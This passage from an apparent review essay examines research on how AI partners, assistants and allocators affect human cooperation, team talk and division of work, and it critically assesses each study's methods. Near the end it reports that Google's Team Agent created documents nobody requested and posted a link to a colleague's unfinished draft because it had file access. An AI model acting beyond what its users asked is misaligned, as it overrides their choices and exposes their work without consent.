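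Later studies suggest that this response depends on the setting. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the original American players. In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese second players reciprocated an AI's trust and 66% reciprocated a person's, but the difference was not significant. A modest gap could still exist in Japan, but it would be much smaller than the American one. Japanese players who exploited the AI also felt guiltier than Americans who did so (2.5 versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6).

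The results for newer AI partners conflict. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games when their partner was an AI, including when another player had handed their decisions to it. But in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), the group's behaviour predicted cooperation, while the label "AI" or "human" did not. Relatively few people exploited a partner they expected to cooperate, whichever label the partner had.

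Conversation and repeated play may account for some of the disagreement. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, most of them against GPT-5.2. Without chat, people cooperated with the machine in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. Pairs of people who chatted before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people did with the machine, though this gap was no longer clear in the last three games.

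Anwar and Georgalos didn't include pairs of people who played in silence, so they can't show whether people would have cooperated less with a silent machine than with a silent person. But their result shows that people don't inevitably exploit a cooperative machine, even when they know it's a machine and have many chances to exploit it.

People treated the two kinds of partner differently. With a human partner, the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move, which fitted 40% of players. With the machine, the most common strategy was to cooperate whatever it did, which also fitted 40% of players, compared with 15% of those with a human partner. Cooperation broke down so rarely that the experiment can't fully distinguish people who would always cooperate from people who never had a reason to stop. Still, the machine cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten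 and rarely defected first, so people had little need to watch it closely. Relaxing in the same way with other people would be riskier.

### Gaming a system that assigns work

Systems that hand out jobs give people a reason to learn the rules and use them, sometimes together. Ride-hailing apps assign rides to drivers and raise fares when few drivers are available. In May 2019, the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were using this rule to raise their fares. Several times a night, they all switched off their apps for a minute or two. The apps detected a shortage of drivers and raised the fare, and the drivers switched back on to collect it.

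This took a good deal of coordination. The drivers had to work out the rule, tell each other about it and agree on when to act. They also had to trust each other, because anyone who stayed online could take the next ride and keep the fare down. This cooperation was a spillover, since it was not part of the apps' objective but the drivers would have had no reason for it without the pricing rule. It helped the drivers at the passengers' expense. The station relied on drivers' accounts, which are good evidence that the practice existed but don't show how common it was or how much it earned them.

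Knowing a dispatch rule can also set workers against each other. Bloomberg reported in September 2020 that some Amazon delivery drivers near Chicago had hung phones in trees outside a delivery station and a Whole Foods shop. The system apparently favoured the closest phone, so these drivers could get offers ahead of others waiting in nearby cars. Each delivery could go to only one driver, so one driver's trick took work from another, whereas the drivers at the airport could all gain from a higher fare and so had a reason to act together.

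### What people tell an assistant

Workers can also influence a system through the information they give it. In *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, Sinchaisri and Wang (2026) mathematically model an assistant that passes reports between two workers whose interests conflict. In their example, two regional managers each know whether local conditions call for more or less activity, and headquarters has a forecast that determines how big the change should be. Each manager privately wants a bigger or smaller change than headquarters does. Both also lose out if their plans differ, so each wants the other to move towards their own preferred plan. The assistant can't check the reports, and each manager makes the final decision for their own region.

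A simple example shows why timing matters. The forecast is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2. Headquarters wants each region to change its activity by that amount, up if local demand is rising and down if it is falling. Half of the managers are keen and want a change one unit larger, while half are reluctant and want a change one unit smaller. The assistant announces only whether the forecast is low (0.5 on average) or high (1.5 on average).

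A reluctant manager whose local demand is rising wants a change of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 (a cut) if the forecast is low and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 (an increase) if it is high. The other manager doesn't know whether this one is keen or reluctant, and so after an honest report expects the average of what the two types want, which is 0.5 or 1.5.

In the model, the advantage of an honest report over a false one is proportional to the change the manager wants multiplied by the change the other manager expects:

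| Forecast | Change the manager wants | Change the other expects after an honest report | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| High | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

If the assistant announces the forecast first and it is low, the manager does better by falsely reporting that demand is falling, which encourages the other manager to cut activity too. If the assistant collects the reports first, the manager has to choose without knowing the forecast. Honesty then lowers the manager's payoff by 0.25 if the forecast turns out low but raises it by 0.75 if the forecast turns out high, because the other manager reacts more strongly to reports when the forecast is high. The average advantage of honesty is (−0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.25, so the manager tells the truth. The assistant gives out the same information in both cases and gets honest reports just by waiting to announce the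 forecast.

The forecast's precision can also matter. If all managers agree with headquarters about the direction of change and differ only over its size, they will report local demand honestly, but a reluctant manager may pretend to be keen when the expected forecast is high enough. The other manager moves only part of the way towards what the reluctant one wants, so exaggerating brings them closer to it.

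If coordination matters little compared with each region getting its own plan right, headquarters can gain by blurring the forecast near that point, which keeps managers honest about their preferences. If coordination matters a lot, headquarters does better to share the full forecast and not learn the preferences, because managers who know each other's preferences start to accommodate them. Managers value this accommodation more than headquarters does, so the policy that is best for the firm can leave both managers worse off than if they had talked to each other without the forecast.

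Choosing carefully what to disclose often brings only small gains. In one example where managers agree on direction, sharing the full forecast cut the firm's losses by about 3.3%, and blurring it in the best way added about 0.07%. In another case, where managers could want opposite directions and coordination mattered a lot, the gain from choosing what to disclose reached about 4.9%.

The model also assumes that workers calculate their interests perfectly and settle on whichever pattern of reporting suits the firm best. Real employees may be more honest, or may lie for reasons the model leaves out. The effects come from the assistant's position between the two workers rather than from its being a machine, since a human go-between with the same information could produce them too.

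### Which responses reach other people

False reports are the most certain to affect how people deal with each other, because colleagues act on them. In the example, the second manager cuts activity because of something the first one made up. If the second manager later finds out, they may stop believing true reports as well. Gaming a dispatch system affects other workers just as directly, because it either needs their help or takes jobs that would have gone to them. Drivers who have organised once may find it easier to organise again, even after the company changes the rule.

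Delegating to a machine affects colleagues when it replaces something they did for each other. This couldn't happen in Ju and Aral's experiment because the pairs had no third member. In a larger team, handing work to the machine could change what other people's jobs include, and people could start talking to each other in the instructing tone they use with the machine.

What people learn about one machine's habits should carry over less to their work with colleagues, because it does little to help them predict how a colleague will behave. Someone who learns that an agent writes good headlines has no reason to expect the same of a coworker.

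Exploitation is harder to predict. The Americans who exploited an AI without guilt still felt guilty about exploiting a person, and Anwar and Georgalos found that people used different strategies with machine and human partners. Both results suggest that people can keep their treatment of machines separate from their treatment of each other. But *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which a population became less cooperative when the machines around it seemed cooperative enough. The separation also fails when the machine acts for somebody. An employee who always claims the best meeting times from a colleague's scheduling assistant is taking them from the colleague.

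## Changes in how people talk to one another

Talk is easy to record and count, so it is a good place to look for spillovers. A machine could change the words people use with each other, the subjects they discuss, or how much they speak and answer. Experiments have found small changes in words and clear changes in subject. Results on how much people speak and answer are mixed, partly because the machines in these experiments did very different jobs.

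### Words and framing

People pick up words from whoever they talk to, including machines. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, tested whether people then use a machine's words when they talk to someone else. In their first study, 97 people, mostly students, each answered five customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT. The chatbot opened with a draft reply, and people typically asked it once to improve the draft. The researchers had instructed it to suggest warm, empathic replies for some participants and formal replies that kept to company guidelines for the others.

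Each person then talked for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which chatbot they had used. The interviewer asked about the work rather than the AI, for example what approach a customer service team should agree on for answering complaints.

Riedl and colleagues used a *permutation test*, which swaps data between the two conditions to see what the results would look like if the condition made no difference. They did so because counting the words that people shared with the chatbot would prove little, since anyone who has just dealt with a refund complaint is likely to say "refund".

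Suppose someone who used the warm chatbot says, "I'd say sorry first, then explain the refund." Their chatbot had used "sorry", "refund" and "understand", so the sentence shares two words with that list. The researchers then replace the list with the words that the formal chatbot showed to a randomly chosen person, such as "regarding", "refund" and "policy". The sentence now shares only one word with the list. Because "refund" is on both lists, the match on it is attributed to the task, while the match on "sorry" counts as an effect of the warm style. The researchers did this for every utterance and repeated the procedure 2,000 times with different random swaps. If the chatbot's style made no difference, people should match the swapped lists as often as their own.

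The real lists differed in this way. "Sorry" was on the lists of 35 people with the warm chatbot and three with the formal one, while "regarding" was on the lists of 32 people with the formal chatbot and three with the warm one. On average, an utterance shared 3.00 words with the person's own list and 2.79 with a swapped list (p = 0.0185). The result was similar when the researchers left out utterances that mentioned the AI.

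The difference is 0.21 words, or about one extra word in every five utterances. Riedl and colleagues report a larger effect, a 16% increase and "roughly one additional word" in a typical 20-word utterance. But 0.21 is only 7.5% of 2.79. The 16% comes from a regression that adjusts for the length of each utterance and each person's general tendency to reuse words. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 36%, so the two percentages are compatible. The extra word is harder to explain, since 16% of 2.79 is less than half a word. A 16% increase would add a whole word only if an utterance already shared about six words with the chatbot, more than twice the average.

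It is also unclear why people reused the words. Someone who has just written several apologetic replies will naturally say "sorry" when describing their approach. This is still an effect of the chatbot, but they may be describing their work accurately rather than absorbing the chatbot's style without noticing.

Some of the shared words may also have come from the person originally. If someone asked the chatbot to offer a discount, "discount" would appear in its reply and perhaps again in the interview. A swapped list comes from somebody else's conversation, so it might not contain the word. Swapping lists between people who used the same chatbot would show how much of the 0.21 comes from this.

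The study is even weaker evidence about coordination, because the interviewer was not a teammate. The participant and interviewer had no joint work to do, so we can't tell whether the chatbot's words would have changed how a colleague understood or answered someone. The study covers AI that people use privately and carry-over that lasts a few minutes.

In Riedl and colleagues' second study, the members of each team shared one assistant. Twenty teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a video call, solving a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. They had to work out hidden rules. For example, a chest has the "octopus curse" if its gems are not touching. At fixed intervals, they heard a recorded message from the assistant, called the Puzzle Master. Half of the teams got useful hints, and the others got misleading or irrelevant ones. Within each half, five teams heard a human voice actor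 and five heard a robotic voice.

Each time someone mentioned one of the puzzle's objects, the researchers noted whether that person used the assistant's name for it. They then used *difference-in-differences* to compare the change in how often people used the assistant's names for objects it had just mentioned with the change for other objects. Suppose a team uses the assistant's name for the octopus curse 40% of the time before a hint about it and 60% afterwards. Over the same period, the team's use of the assistant's names for other objects rises by 10 percentage points. The estimated effect of the hint is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points.

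For the five curses, which were the core of the puzzle, teams' use of the assistant's names rose by 6 points on average. Adding up the regression coefficients gives an estimate for each version of the assistant:

| Voice | Useful hints | Useless hints |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 15 points | 11 points |
| Robotic | 6 points | −1 point |

People have good reason to adopt a useful hint's wording, because they learn the name along with the rule. A shared name also makes the rule easier to discuss, so this spillover may well have helped the teams.

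The pattern was different for two minor objects. After the assistant mentioned one of them, teams with useless hints used the assistant's name for it 11 points more, while teams with useful hints used it 16 points less. Riedl and colleagues suggest that people can resist a bad assistant on the main problem but still unconsciously pick up its words for minor things. This doesn't explain why teams with useful hints moved away from the assistant's words. It also doesn't fit the teams that heard useless hints in a human voice, which seem to have adopted the assistant's names for the curses too.

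### Attention and cohesion

Using the same method, Riedl and colleagues also found that teams discussed an object more just after the assistant had mentioned it (p < 0.001). This is not very surprising, since hints are meant to direct attention, and a person who said "look at the gaps between the gems" would presumably have had a similar effect.

This influence could still matter for coordination. A team on a call can discuss only one thing at a time, and a machine that speaks on a timer may interrupt two people who are working something out. A bad hint can also mislead the whole team at once, whereas a bad idea from a private assistant misleads one person, whose colleagues can then object. The finding doesn't show whether teams dropped anything useful to follow the assistant. A facilitator can also use this influence well, for example by bringing up people affected by a decision whom the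 group has forgotten, as one of the agents in Nixon and colleagues' five-week study was designed to do.

After the puzzle, participants answered six questions about how much their team agreed on strategy. Such questions are a common way to measure a *shared mental model*, which is team members' shared understanding of the task and of each other's part in it. Teams with useful hints reported similar levels of agreement whichever voice they heard. Among teams with useless hints, those that heard the human voice reported less agreement than those that heard the robotic voice.

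These differences are less certain than they look. The analysis treated the 69 participants as independent, although teammates were describing the same 40 minutes, and only five teams used each version of the assistant. The reported F value of 5.5 would normally give a p-value of about 0.002, but the paper reports 0.041, possibly because the researchers applied a correction. People can also feel that they agree on a strategy while each has a different one in mind.

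Riedl and colleagues also counted pronouns, since teams that say "we" a lot tend to be more cohesive. "We" was the most common pronoun in teams that heard useful hints in a human voice, but rare in teams that heard useless hints in a human voice. Teams that heard useless hints in a robotic voice showed the strongest signs of cohesion. The researchers suggest that these teams united against a machine that was obviously an outsider, and that this was harder when the machine sounded like a person.

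Nixon and colleagues suggested something similar about students who had to cope with an unhelpful agent. Both explanations are guesses made after seeing the results, so their agreement adds little evidence. Each pronoun figure is also a total for five teams, so one or two talkative teams could have produced much of the pattern. Teammates may also say "we" more just because they know each other better. In Nixon and colleagues' study, students used more words like "we" in their spoken reflections as the weeks went on, whichever agent they had.

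All 20 puzzle teams had the assistant, so the study can't show whether it changed how cohesive they were. It also can't show that the effects came specifically from AI, because no team heard the same messages from someone they believed to be human, and half of the teams were actually listening to recordings of a person. Riedl and colleagues conclude that mere exposure to AI drives the effects, but they accept that written instructions would probably produce similar ones.

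The study shows that an assistant can direct a team's conversation even if the team doesn't accept it. People generally didn't trust the Puzzle Master, and 77% did not see it as part of the team.

### Who speaks and who gets an answer

An AI that can answer everything may take up much more of a conversation than a recorded assistant, which can't reply and so takes up only a few moments. People may then have less reason to answer each other.

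Nixon's group tested this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a July 2026 paper. SmarterArticles (2026) gives its main figures in *The Loudest Voice in the Room*. About 80 students at the University of California, Irvine, had 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send a rescue team up a mountain in a storm. Halfway through, they learned that the stranded climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen teams had three students, and 16 had two students and an AI called Clever Lamarr, instructed to act as a peer.

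The main outcome was *responsivity*, or how much a person's messages respond to what others in the group have said. Software estimates it by comparing messages with earlier ones. A related score, social impact, measures how much others respond to that person's messages.

| Average score | Students with an AI teammate | Students in all-human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
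| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The first two scores were about a third lower in teams with an AI. The difference in belonging was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. Students with an AI also felt that influence was shared less equally, and this result was clearer. Their messages contained about as much new information as those of students in all-human teams, but built less on what others said.

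The AI talked more than anyone else in each of its 16 teams, although its messages contained less new information than the students'. Students took up its messages about as much as each other's. The researchers call it a potential "relational displacer" because it may speak where one person would otherwise have responded to another.

Students with an AI also participated less. SmarterArticles takes this as a sign that the AI crowded them out, but if participation was measured as each person's share of the talk, the drop may only reflect that the AI's messages count toward the total. In a team of three students, the average share is always one third. In a team of two students and an AI that produces half of the conversation, the students average a quarter each, even if they write as much as they would have without it.

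The number of people also complicates the other results. A student with an AI had one fellow student to respond to, rather than the two in an all-human team. As in Ju and Aral's experiment, the AI replaced a person, so researchers would need further groups to separate the effect of adding an AI from that of removing a person. Graffius (2026) points out in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that smaller groups have different patterns of participation even without an AI. This makes it hard to say how much of the gap the AI caused.

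Graffius also argues that the findings apply to one particular AI rather than to AI teammates in general. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, and could write at most 50 tokens (roughly 35 to 40 words) at a time, which may partly explain why its messages contained so little. A stronger model would probably contribute better ideas, but it wouldn't necessarily talk less, and better ideas might give students even more reason to reply to the AI instead of each other.

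Within the AI teams, students felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation (r = −0.52). With only 16 teams, this correlation is compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a very strong one. The AI's talking may have made students feel less valued, or students who felt ignored may have talked less, which left the AI with a larger share of the conversation. The researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, so they can't tell which happened.

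They found no sign that the gap grew during the session. Four tests compared how the two kinds of team changed around the news about the climber, and none showed a difference. The researchers conclude that the gap "appears immediate rather than emergent". But 33 teams are too few to rule out a modest change, and the participants were strangers who knew each other only by random nicknames. Over several weeks, they might have learned to ignore the AI or become used to ignoring each other.

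Other studies have found that AI teammates talk a lot. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, an AI teammate based on GPT-4 often took the lead in the group's thinking. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), an AI crew member controlled thrust. It spoke more often and for longer than its human crewmates, who spoke less than people in all-human crews. The researchers suggest that this may have contributed to the mixed crews' lower performance, but here too the AI had taken a person's place.

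A quieter agent might avoid the problem, but Nixon and colleagues' five-week study doesn't settle this. It had no all-human teams for comparison. Each team also had only about three students plus the agent, so even the study's limit of 30% of turns let the agent take slightly more than an equal share.

In that study, students' replies to the agent contained fewer words of agreement, less social language and fewer exclamation marks than their replies to each other. If students had carried their manner with the agent over to their teammates, the two kinds of reply should have grown alike. They stayed clearly different, which suggests that students could be brisk with the agent and still friendly with each other. Students might have been even friendlier with each other without the agent.

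### AI teammates that people take for humans

In all these experiments, people's ideas about AI could have influenced how they behaved. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) removed much of this influence by not telling people that AI was involved. They put 905 people into groups of three for ten-minute text chats. The groups ranked survival equipment, discussed an ethical dilemma or wrote a story. Each group member, human or AI, was named Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

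Some groups had three people, and the others had one or two AI members. Yan and colleagues instructed each AI to be either supportive (encouraging people and building consensus) or contrarian (questioning people and disagreeing). People were not good at telling which teammates were AI.

Contrarian AIs lowered the quality of the discussion, as judged by outside raters. They also lowered people's *psychological safety*, the sense that they can take risks in a group without being embarrassed or punished. Supportive AIs improved the discussion and had no effect on safety. These results held after adjusting for how well each person detected the AI, so the AI's manner seems to matter even when people don't know they are talking to an AI. The researchers didn't test whether telling people about the AI would change these effects.

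Comparing the supportive and contrarian AI personas avoids the group-size problem because each AI was placed with a pair of people. The comparison is therefore better evidence than the rescue experiment that an AI's behaviour, and not just the loss of a person, affects a group.

But it is not clear that the effect extended to how people treated each other. For 266 of the participants, both teammates were AIs, so they had no other human to coordinate with. People in the other mixed groups may have felt less safe because "Kevin" kept disagreeing with them, even if the other human was as kind as usual. The quality ratings have a similar problem. If raters judged the whole conversation, a supportive AI could have raised the ratings just by writing good messages. A better test would compare only what the two people said to each other.

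The results also don't mean that AIs should never disagree with people. In Nixon and colleagues' study, students rated the challenging agent more helpful than the supportive one, but they knew it was an AI, and it mostly asked "what if" questions. Someone who thinks a stranger is attacking their ideas may react differently.

### An AI that gives people something to discuss

The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment with a simulated factory, which the University of Kansas describes in *Human-AI interactions stimulate coordination among co-workers and improve team performance, study finds*. The paper, *Does Artificial Intelligence Stimulate or Diminish Human Interactions?* by Hall, Gardner and Wright, appeared in *Production and Operations Management*. Teams of three ran the factory for ten rounds, with one person managing operations, another quality and the third demand. They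 had to adjust to changes in the plant's performance and in what customers wanted. An AI gave them recommendations.

People most commonly used the AI's recommendations as a "conversation starter", and Hall and his co-authors conclude that this improved both coordination and performance. They had wondered whether people would concentrate on the AI and ignore their teammates, and some people did simply copy its recommendations. Hall suggests that the AI helped people get past their initial confusion about the task, which left them more time for each other. He also thinks it helped new teammates trust each other, because a suggestion the AI supports amounts to "two opinions in one".

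The university's account includes no figures and no information about whether any teams worked without the AI. People who often discuss an AI's advice may not be talking to each other more than they otherwise would, since they might have spent the same time discussing their own ideas.

When an AI agrees with a colleague's conclusion, a teammate has two opinions to go on only if the colleague reached it alone. If the colleague got the idea from the AI, the teammate is counting one opinion twice. A team whose members all consult the same AI could therefore become more trusting and more confident without being right more often.

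Still, the result is plausible, and it is worth asking why this AI apparently brought people together when the one in the rescue experiment seemed to do the opposite. The two experiments differed in several ways at once, as did the one with the crew:

| | Rescue decision | Crew with an AI | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's role | Teammate | Teammate | Adviser |
| The AI's part in the talk | Spoke most | Spoke most | Gave advice for people to discuss |
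| Did it replace a person? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did people have separate roles? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reported result | Students built less on each other's messages | People talked less | People talked about the advice |

One explanation is that people in the factory had to consult each other. A quality manager can't set sensible targets without knowing what operations can deliver, whereas in the rescue experiment any student could argue for any decision. This can't be the whole explanation, because people in the crew also had separate roles and still talked less when an AI held one of them.

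The factory's AI also worked as an adviser and left the conversation to people. People can discuss an adviser's recommendation with each other, rather than replying to the AI as they would to a teammate. Yan and colleagues' results support the general idea that an AI's role matters, since supportive and contrarian AIs had different effects in the same position in the group. However, neither their study nor Nixon and colleagues' compared a teammate with an adviser, and none of these experiments varied how much the AI said while keeping its role the same.

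The simplest explanation is that the factory teams kept all three members. In both experiments where people responded to each other less, the AI had replaced someone, so there was one fewer person to talk to. This fits all three results but can't explain everything that happens in real workplaces. Google's Team Agent joined existing teams without replacing anyone, and one user still said that colleagues had stopped answering questions.

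If that user was right, the need to consult each other seems to matter. In a large team chat, anyone might answer a question, so each person can leave it to somebody else or to the agent. In the factory, only one person was in charge of quality. If the operations manager needed to know what the quality manager had decided, a general reply from the AI or help from another colleague would not be enough. An AI is probably more likely to silence people whose answers are interchangeable than people who each have something the others need.

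## Changes in who does which work

In the simulated factory, people kept talking because each had a job that the others couldn't do. A machine can change people's jobs by taking over one member's part in the team, letting people do work they used to need a colleague for, or deciding who gets which task. The team may produce more as a result, but its members may be less able to rely on each other.

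### Replacing a teammate

*Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) studied what happens when a machine replaces a member of a team that has already played together. The teams played Dash and Dine, a video game in which players have one minute to fetch the ingredients for a recipe. Kogut described the design in a Harvard Business Review interview, *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024). Everyone first played four rounds alone so that the researchers could measure their skill. The researchers then formed 110 teams of two and had two teams play at a time on the same screen. They called each group of four a "firm", because partners had to fetch ingredients together and both teams had to keep their characters from colliding. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams, and the teams played six more.

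Playing alone, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients per round, while people averaged 6.4 and only 3% of them beat it. But in the first round after the AI replaced a team member, teams with the AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that kept both members. The gap was about half as large over the next four rounds and was gone by the last one. Over all six rounds, the gap averaged (8 + 4 × 4 + 0) / 6 = 4%, or about three ingredients in total. If solo scores added up, a team that swapped an average person for the AI would have gained about one ingredient per round.

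Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* attributes the decline partly to worse coordination, since people anticipated other players' movements less well and bumped into them more. After six rounds together, two partners have presumably settled who heads for which ingredient and who gives way. The AI was faster than most people but had not been part of working that out.

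A person left with the AI no longer had a human teammate, so in this game they could coordinate only with the people on the neighbouring team. That coordination also suffered. All-human teams that shared a screen with an AI did worse in the first round after the swap, and their losses made up half of the firms' total decline. Measuring only the teams with an AI would have missed that half, and using the neighbouring teams as the comparison group would have hidden almost all of the decline.

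A new human partner would also upset a team's habits. To account for this, the researchers planned to choose at random whether an AI or another person would replace the team member, according to the experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2019). But the figures above compare teams that got an AI with teams that didn't change, so they include the effect of losing a familiar partner. Kogut argues that only the AI disrupted the neighbouring team as well. That would be good evidence that the AI itself mattered, but he gives no figures for new human players in the interview.

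The people who stayed also contributed less. An earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI* lists lower trust and individual effort among the effects of automation, and Columbia Business School reports that individuals became less productive. Although the whole team shared any bonus, 84% of people preferred their human teammates to the AI. Kogut concludes from surveys taken halfway through and at the end that the AI made teams less sociable, which reduced people's motivation, effort and trust.

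This explanation is plausible, but lower output doesn't prove that people tried less hard. Someone may collect fewer ingredients because the AI reached them first, or because they kept bumping into it. Two surveys also can't establish that people became less sociable before, rather than after, they lost motivation.

Skilled teams collected slightly more after gaining an AI, according to Harvard Business Review. Their routines may have been easier for a newcomer to fit into, as Columbia Business School suggests. Skilled players may also have more attention to spare for watching an unfamiliar partner.

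The score recovered within six minutes of play, but people reported more suspicion of AI after playing with it than before, which the score alone would not have shown. This fits *AI-teaming*, a 2024 review by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, which found that trust in AI teammates tends to decline over time because people expect too much of them at first.

### Doing without a colleague's expertise

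AI can also change the division of work without replacing anyone. At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, new products usually begin with a small team that pairs a technical specialist from research and development (R&D) with a commercial specialist. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could give one specialist what the other would have contributed. The working paper covers 776 professionals. The final version, published in *Organization Science* in June 2026, analyses 791 people, of whom 776 completed all the surveys.

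In a one-day online workshop, the researchers asked people to develop a new idea for their own part of the business. They randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair made up of one specialist of each kind, and with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Quality, compared with one person without AI |
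|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | – |
| Two people without AI | 115 | About 6.3% higher |
| One person with AI | 155 | About 9.6% higher |
| Two people with AI | 126 | About 10.2% higher |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. AI also changed what people proposed. Evaluators rated how technical each proposal was. Among people who worked alone without AI, R&D specialists leaned towards technical ideas and commercial specialists towards commercial ones. This difference disappeared among people who worked alone with AI. Quality didn't depend on how technical a proposal was, so the more balanced proposals were not worse.

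The effect on pairs is less clear. Pairs without AI tended to write proposals that were either technical or commercial, which *The Cybernetic Teammate* attributes to the more influential partner getting their way. With AI, more proposals fell in between. But the statistic used to detect two clusters fell only from 0.564 to 0.482. A flat distribution scores about 0.555, so even the pairs without AI barely showed two clusters. Elsewhere, the paper credits pairs without AI with balanced proposals, which is hard to reconcile with one partner dominating. The researchers transcribed the pairs' conversations, so it should be possible to check whose ideas prevailed.

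Employees with little experience of the task had the most to gain from being able to work without a colleague. Among those who rarely develop new products, pairs without AI did hardly any better than individuals without it. An employee from this group working alone with AI did about as well as a pair without AI that included someone experienced. This could reduce waiting at the company, where executives had told the researchers that it was difficult even to find a time for both kinds of specialist to meet.

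The researchers also estimated how much of the AI's benefit came from replacing a colleague. AI raised quality by 0.37 standard deviations for people working alone and by about 0.15 for pairs. If the 0.15 is what AI adds when a colleague is already there, the other 0.22, or about 60% of the benefit to individuals, would come from AI doing part of a colleague's job. The researchers call this split indicative. It is very uncertain because the gain for pairs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

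Some results suggest that a human colleague still contributed something. Each individual or pair wrote down five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Random choice would pick the best idea 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that colleagues raise objections while a chatbot tends to agree, though they note that people may not have asked the AI to help them choose. Pairs with AI also produced a top-10% proposal about 15% of the time, compared with about 8% for individuals with AI. The statistical evidence for that difference is borderline (p = 0.061), but a company that cares mostly about its few best ideas might want to keep its pairs.

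The chatbot in this experiment answered requests and did not steer anyone. The experiment also measured proposals rather than working relationships. Most of the partners barely knew each other, so few had a long-standing colleague to stop consulting, and the workshop lasted one day. We therefore don't know whether an R&D specialist who has written a good commercial plan with AI has learned something about commerce or only relied on what the AI supplied. The AI wrote most of the sentences in many of the submitted proposals. The researchers also raise this question, and a second task without AI would help to answer it.

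### From writing together to reviewing

In other jobs, people may still work together but on a different part of the task. *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (Tomaz, Guenes et al., 2026) followed three software teams at a consulting firm for about 13 months, before and after they received an internal chatbot and GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. It reports that developers spent less time writing code together and more time reviewing and integrating it.

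The evidence for this change is very weak. It consists of one sentence about "qualitative feedback", with no count of hours or of the developers who mentioned it. The study had 21 participants and no comparison teams. The researchers interviewed people before the tools arrived and later ran surveys about satisfaction, efficiency and performance, but not collaboration. They also ran training workshops and set up a channel for sharing tips, which gave people new reasons to talk regardless of what the tools did.

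Still, the change is worth testing for, because people learn different things from writing and reviewing. Two developers who write code together hear each other's reasons and see the options they reject, so either can take over later. A reviewer mostly sees the result, and if an AI wrote much of the code, its nominal author may not know the reasons either. But a team can spread reviewing among more people than can write together, so more people may know a little about each part of the program.

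Tomaz and colleagues think the change may have kept teams cohesive while saving effort on communication, but they did not measure cohesion. Their productivity figures are inconclusive. In the one project with suitable data, developers completed 59% more story points (a team's own estimate of the size of its tasks), but they also planned far more, and the share of planned points they completed fell from 63% to 39%. Work could have piled up because people were waiting for reviews, or because the teams had become too optimistic. Records of who wrote and who reviewed each code change would help distinguish these explanations.

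### Handing out work

An allocator changes roles more directly. People may read the share of the work it gives them, or gives a colleague, as a judgement of that person's ability or effort. The following example is a prediction, not an experimental result.

Suppose Ana solves 80% of a support team's hard cases and Ben solves 76%. An AI system that is rewarded for the number of cases solved sends every hard case to Ana, so a difference of four percentage points becomes a complete division of labour. Ben gets no more practice, and the gap grows. Their colleagues see only that Ana gets all the hard cases, not the percentages, and may conclude that Ben can't handle them. When Ana goes on holiday, the team has to rely on Ben, who hasn't worked on a hard case for months.

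People's reactions to the unequal split would depend on how they explain it. Colleagues who think the machine measures skill accurately may think less of Ben. If they think it assigns cases arbitrarily, they may blame the machine and sympathise with him. If they suspect Ana of gaming the system, as some delivery drivers did by hanging phones in trees, they may resent her.

Results alone would not reveal any of this. For example, the larger surplus under Koster's allocator doesn't show whether players thought worse of somebody whose share had shrunk. Researchers could measure the machine's effect by giving teams the same unequal split and telling them that it came from a machine, a manager or a coin toss. They would then need to ask teammates what they thought of each other, as well as whether the split was fair.

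Google's Team Agent offers a small, real example of how an assignment can affect the way people deal with each other. One user told Qadri and colleagues that the agent interrupted a lively team chat discussion to ask whether two people would like to meet, when they were happy to carry on in the chat. Another user pointed out that such a suggestion creates a "social obligation", because one colleague now has to turn down a meeting with the other, even though neither wanted it.

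### Unwritten rules about responsibility

Teams rarely write down who may interrupt a discussion, start a document or correct a colleague. Team Agent broke some of these unwritten rules, which made them visible. It turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody had asked for or opened. Many developers lost part of a morning to its mistaken comments on documents. Once, when a participant told teammates that a poster was coming along well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft. It had access to the file, but a human colleague would probably have known to wait.

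People then had to decide who was in charge of the agent, which one participant compared to an intern taking instructions from nine people. They also disagreed about whether it should direct them. One welcomed a private message from the agent about work that no longer matched the team's plan, while another said people didn't want to be "babysat". Some thought only a person, such as a manager, should give feedback on someone's work. But one manager thought an agent could be useful for speaking up about the manager's own behaviour when nobody else dared to.

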